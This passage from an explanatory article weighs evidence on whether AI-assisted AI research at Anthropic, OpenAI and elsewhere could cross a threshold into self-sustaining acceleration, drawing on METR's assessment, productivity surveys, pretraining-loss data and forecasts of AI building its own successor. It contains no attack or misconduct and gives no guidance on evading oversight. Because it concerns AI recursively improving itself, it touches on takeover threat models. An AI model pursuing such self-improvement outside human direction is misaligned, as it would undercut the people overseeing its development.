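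In the experiments so far, newer models have found more improvement than older ones. In METR's test, Opus 4.1 found no real improvement and Opus 4.8 found a 1.5 per cent improvement. In the step-counting contest, Opus 4.8 removed 272 steps in about three days and Opus 5 removed 370. These results show no sign that successive models are running out of improvements to find.

But these comparisons don't measure *k* either, because each model started from the same code, not from its predecessor's improved version. Opus 5 could find all the same improvements that Opus 4.8 had found. The older model's discoveries in the contest also aren't known to have helped make the newer one better. Companies build each new model with more chips and more human research, and those could account for the whole improvement.

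A direct test would use one model's discoveries to train its successor, while keeping staff and chips fixed. The successor would start from the improved code and look for further improvements. The process would be above the threshold if the percentage gain in *A* grew from one model to the next, and below it if the gain shrank.

No one appears to have published such a test with leading models. It would need at least three generations of models, and by Ord's account, each round of improvements to pretraining would take months. A laboratory could run the test much faster with small models, but those may be too weak to do useful research. Letting a large model rewrite only its own tools would also be quick, but it would not test a series of models.

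## Measurements inside AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Without a direct test on successive models, the best evidence comes from figures that companies have published on how much AI helps their researchers, and from an outside group that spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining one company's internal records. The most useful measure would be how much more research a laboratory gets from each increase in AI capability. The speed of progress and the share of code that AI writes are poor substitutes, because progress also speeds up when a company hires people or buys chips, and coding is only part of research.

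### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. A point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their calculation has three inputs:

- The return to research (*r*) is 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency (*A*) and research effort both triple every year.
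- Each doubling of *A* adds about 4.5 points to the index. (They express this as 6.5 points each time *A* rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.)
- The third input is how much extra research effort each point brings. They had almost no data on this, so they worked out how large it would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

When *r* is 1, a laboratory needs twice the research effort after each doubling of *A* to keep *A* growing at the same percentage rate. With staff and chips fixed, the extra effort has to come from better AI, so 4.5 points must be enough to double the effort. This requires a continuously compounded increase of 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point.

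They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points is a rise of about 9 per cent a point, or (ln 4)/16. At the threshold rate, 16 points would have multiplied research effort almost twelvefold.

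On these figures, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be (0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56). The match between the speed-up and the 16 points is rough because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### How far the inputs could move the result

The two METR researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note. The table changes one input at a time. The tenfold growth in *A* is Epoch AI's estimate, and the other two alternatives are only illustrations.

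| Input | Value used | Alternative | New threshold per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of *A* | 3-fold | 10-fold | 7 per cent |
| Yearly growth of research effort | 3-fold | 5-fold | 23 per cent |
| Points gained when *A* rises 2.7-fold | 6.5 | 4 | 25 per cent |

The first change would reverse the conclusion, since 9 per cent a point is above the threshold of 7 per cent. The threefold figure dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, so it may well be too low. But the growth of research effort has probably sped up too.

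Cunningham and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They left this compute out of their calculation because they did not know how much companies spend on it. If it made up 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that rate, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the threshold would be 21 per cent.

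The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Using it for better algorithms assumes that tripling *A* raises capability as much as tripling training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If new algorithms add less capability when compute stays fixed, the threshold is higher.

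The 9 per cent estimate may be too high. It is based on a fourfold speed-up that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. The speed-up also applies only to people's work, and research needs compute for experiments too. If labour has a third of the weight and compute has the rest, making labour four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 per cent, and the gain per point falls to about 3 per cent.

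An average over 16 points could, however, hide a recent increase. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the last four points would have added 17 per cent each, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising in roughly this way, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

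Their paper also suggests a way to estimate the return without relying on self-reported productivity. From older studies of how companies can trade training compute against running costs, they infer that one index point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the gain in total research effort. If the figure is 30 per cent, just over half of research spending would have to go on running AI to reach the threshold. If it is 15 per cent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. With tenfold growth in *A*, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half.

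OpenAI published the hundredfold rise but not the share itself, which makes the figure much less informative. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would leave the laboratory far from these levels, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would put it close to the threshold. The figure does show that OpenAI greatly increased one input to research. It also suggests that the company expected a good return, which is weak evidence of stronger feedback.

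### What staff report and what trials find

The fourfold speed-up comes from a survey in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey.

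People can easily misjudge how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

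An exaggeration of this size matters less than it seems if it stays constant. The increase from a believed speed of 1.25 in early 2025 to one of 4 in 2026 is about 7 per cent a point over the same 16 points, and dividing both speeds by the same factor would not change that. The real return would be lower if people exaggerate more as they come to rely on AI. The comparison is loose in any case, because the two groups did different work.

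METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the people who gained most from AI were most likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

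METR then surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they used AI at work. Their self-reported productivity gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written shortly before Mythos was announced, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the time of writing. Gains of 1.4 to 2 times over 16 points would mean a return of only 2 to 4 per cent a point, well below the threshold under any of the assumptions in the table.

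Anthropic has also published measures that do not rely on staff estimates of their own speed. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in *When AI builds itself* that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more research, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase implies that each researcher's output at least doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

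Under a standard economic formula, if coding has a weight of one third in research and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output (the cube root of 8 is 2). With a weight of one half, output rises 2.8-fold, and with a weight of one fifth, 1.5-fold. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, in which case the true increase in coding output is less than eightfold.

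Favaro and Clark also measured judgement by comparing Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. In the apple-picking model, choosing what to try may be one of the high branches. But a better choice could save an hour or a month, so the percentage cannot be converted into a gain in research per index point. The Mythos Preview system card reports that the model beat people who had 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but that AI models still failed most complex debugging problems.

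### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

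METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of AI's share as about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. AI helped mainly by assisting people, and only to a small extent by contributing on its own.

This is stronger evidence of feedback than the surveys, because it measures the laboratory's results and rules out one important outside input. It does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because weaker feedback can also double the pace of progress. Below the threshold, feedback eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is its strength and the threshold is 1, so a strength of 0.5 is enough for a doubling. The 9 per cent estimate implies a strength of 0.56, which would eventually make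 progress 2.3 times as fast. METR's result is therefore close to what we would expect from Cunningham and colleagues' below-threshold figures. A laboratory above the threshold would also pass through a doubling, but its pace would keep rising even after its staff and chips stopped growing.

The doubling probably understates how much software progress has sped up. Suppose *A* used to triple each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, and both add to the index in the same way. If the index starts to rise twice as fast while compute keeps growing at the same rate, better software has to account for the whole difference, so *A* would have to grow about fortyfold a year. This figure includes improvements from every stage of training, and would be lower if scores on the index have risen faster than real ability.

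According to Infobae, METR warns that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

Two outside commentators offered other explanations for the same kind of data. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit later. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up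 around the arrival of reasoning models, which supports the first part of this account.

If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling came mostly from a new training method and would not be evidence of feedback. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. METR also saw internal records that nostalgebraist could not. Further progress could help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's progress was roughly steady after its jump in 2024, so a further acceleration at Anthropic would be hard to explain as the delayed effect of reasoning models.

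*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) describes the other alternative, a single jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This also fits METR's graph well. Even if AI caused all of it, a lasting speed-up of 1.63 times would need a feedback strength of only about 0.4.

Readers cannot choose between these accounts by checking METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could have helped other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.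 It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this finding.

Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In informal polls in October 2026, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

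Even taken at face value, the polls would not clearly put Anthropic above the threshold. A doubling of productivity meets the 15 per cent threshold only if the two models are less than about 4.5 points apart. On the trend that dprkay uses, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, so three months of progress would add about 7 points. That gives a return of just under 10 per cent a point, which is close to the earlier survey's estimate if the two indices have similar scales. If labour has a third of the weight, a twelvefold gain in productivity would raise total research effort about 2.3-fold, which fits better with a laboratory whose progress has only doubled.

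Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research, which is different from the threshold for self-sustaining growth. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. A laboratory could pass a policy threshold of this kind with feedback well below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, as the doubling at a feedback strength of 0.5 illustrates.

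### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of measurement in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how well the company's models predict text immediately after pretraining. The test material comes from OpenAI's own code, which it kept out of the training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next token, or piece of text. Pachocki gives its logarithm, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

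| Model or stage | Approximate loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later upgrade | 0.76 | a run of solutions to open mathematical problems |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

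OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. Pachocki adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, so feedback from AI into its own development may account for more of the progress that follows.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) gives a fuller version of this explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the bend in the graph, it trained a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. The company could then apply its accumulated ideas all at once, with far more compute than its earlier models had used. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but regards it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

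The published figures are consistent with a backlog of this kind. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Much of the sevenfold contrast may therefore be due to slow progress in the earlier period. If a laboratory normally lowered its loss by 0.08 a year, made no progress for two years and then caught up in one, it would lower the loss by 0.24 in that year. This would look like a sharp acceleration compared with the previous two years, although the average over all three years would still be 0.08 a year.

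The graph has technical weaknesses too. OpenAI had little held-out data to test on, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to thezvi, who doubts it.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Reinforcement learning produced much of that 22-point gain. A fall in loss therefore cannot be converted into index points, so it cannot be used to assess the 15 per cent threshold. If OpenAI published the research effort and compute behind each model, readers could see how much of the fall in loss those inputs explain.

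Pachocki's forecast is more directly about feedback. After OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another, he thought it conceivable that AI would bring a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Mathematics shows how abruptly AI can become useful in a field, but a proof needs no training runs, and Pachocki accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments. He still considers a burst possible because deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. In the apple-picking model, a more capable AI might find many valuable apples that people had overlooked. That would bring a rapid gain, but whether it lasted would depend on how many more apples the next AI could reach.

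### How forecasts have changed

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* dates from August 2025, before most of these measurements. METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by *A*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

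If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and *A* triples, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Tripling the growth rate means cubing that number, to about 2,500-fold a year. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic corresponds to squaring it, to about 180-fold. By October 2026 Anthropic had therefore gone roughly halfway from the old rate to the tripled one, with more than two years left. The forecasts now look too low, but the event has not happened unless the true figure for Anthropic is at the top of METR's range. The comparison assumes that Anthropic's index tracks effective compute as closely as the older public index did.

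Later forecasts also underestimated the change. thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A few weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic put the factor at 1.5 or more.

According to thezvi, METR's assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He considers the doubled pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. If that trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

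These revised forecasts rely on data from Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm METR's findings. Todd's forecast also concerns when AI could replace researchers and does not address whether progress would then accelerate. Nor does Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast, which gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts, including recent updates from the leaders of the AI Futures Project, rely too heavily on tidy tests. He uses OpenAI's data on the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in the company's own work. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. He thinks Google's data also suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work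 than in tests.

Four months is a short period, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. His results are also compatible with METR's, which concern well-specified tasks. But Naam's results are directly relevant to the missing input in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If AI's scores rise much faster than its ability to do messy research, each extra point adds less to research, and a laboratory could gain points very quickly without getting closer to the 15 per cent threshold.
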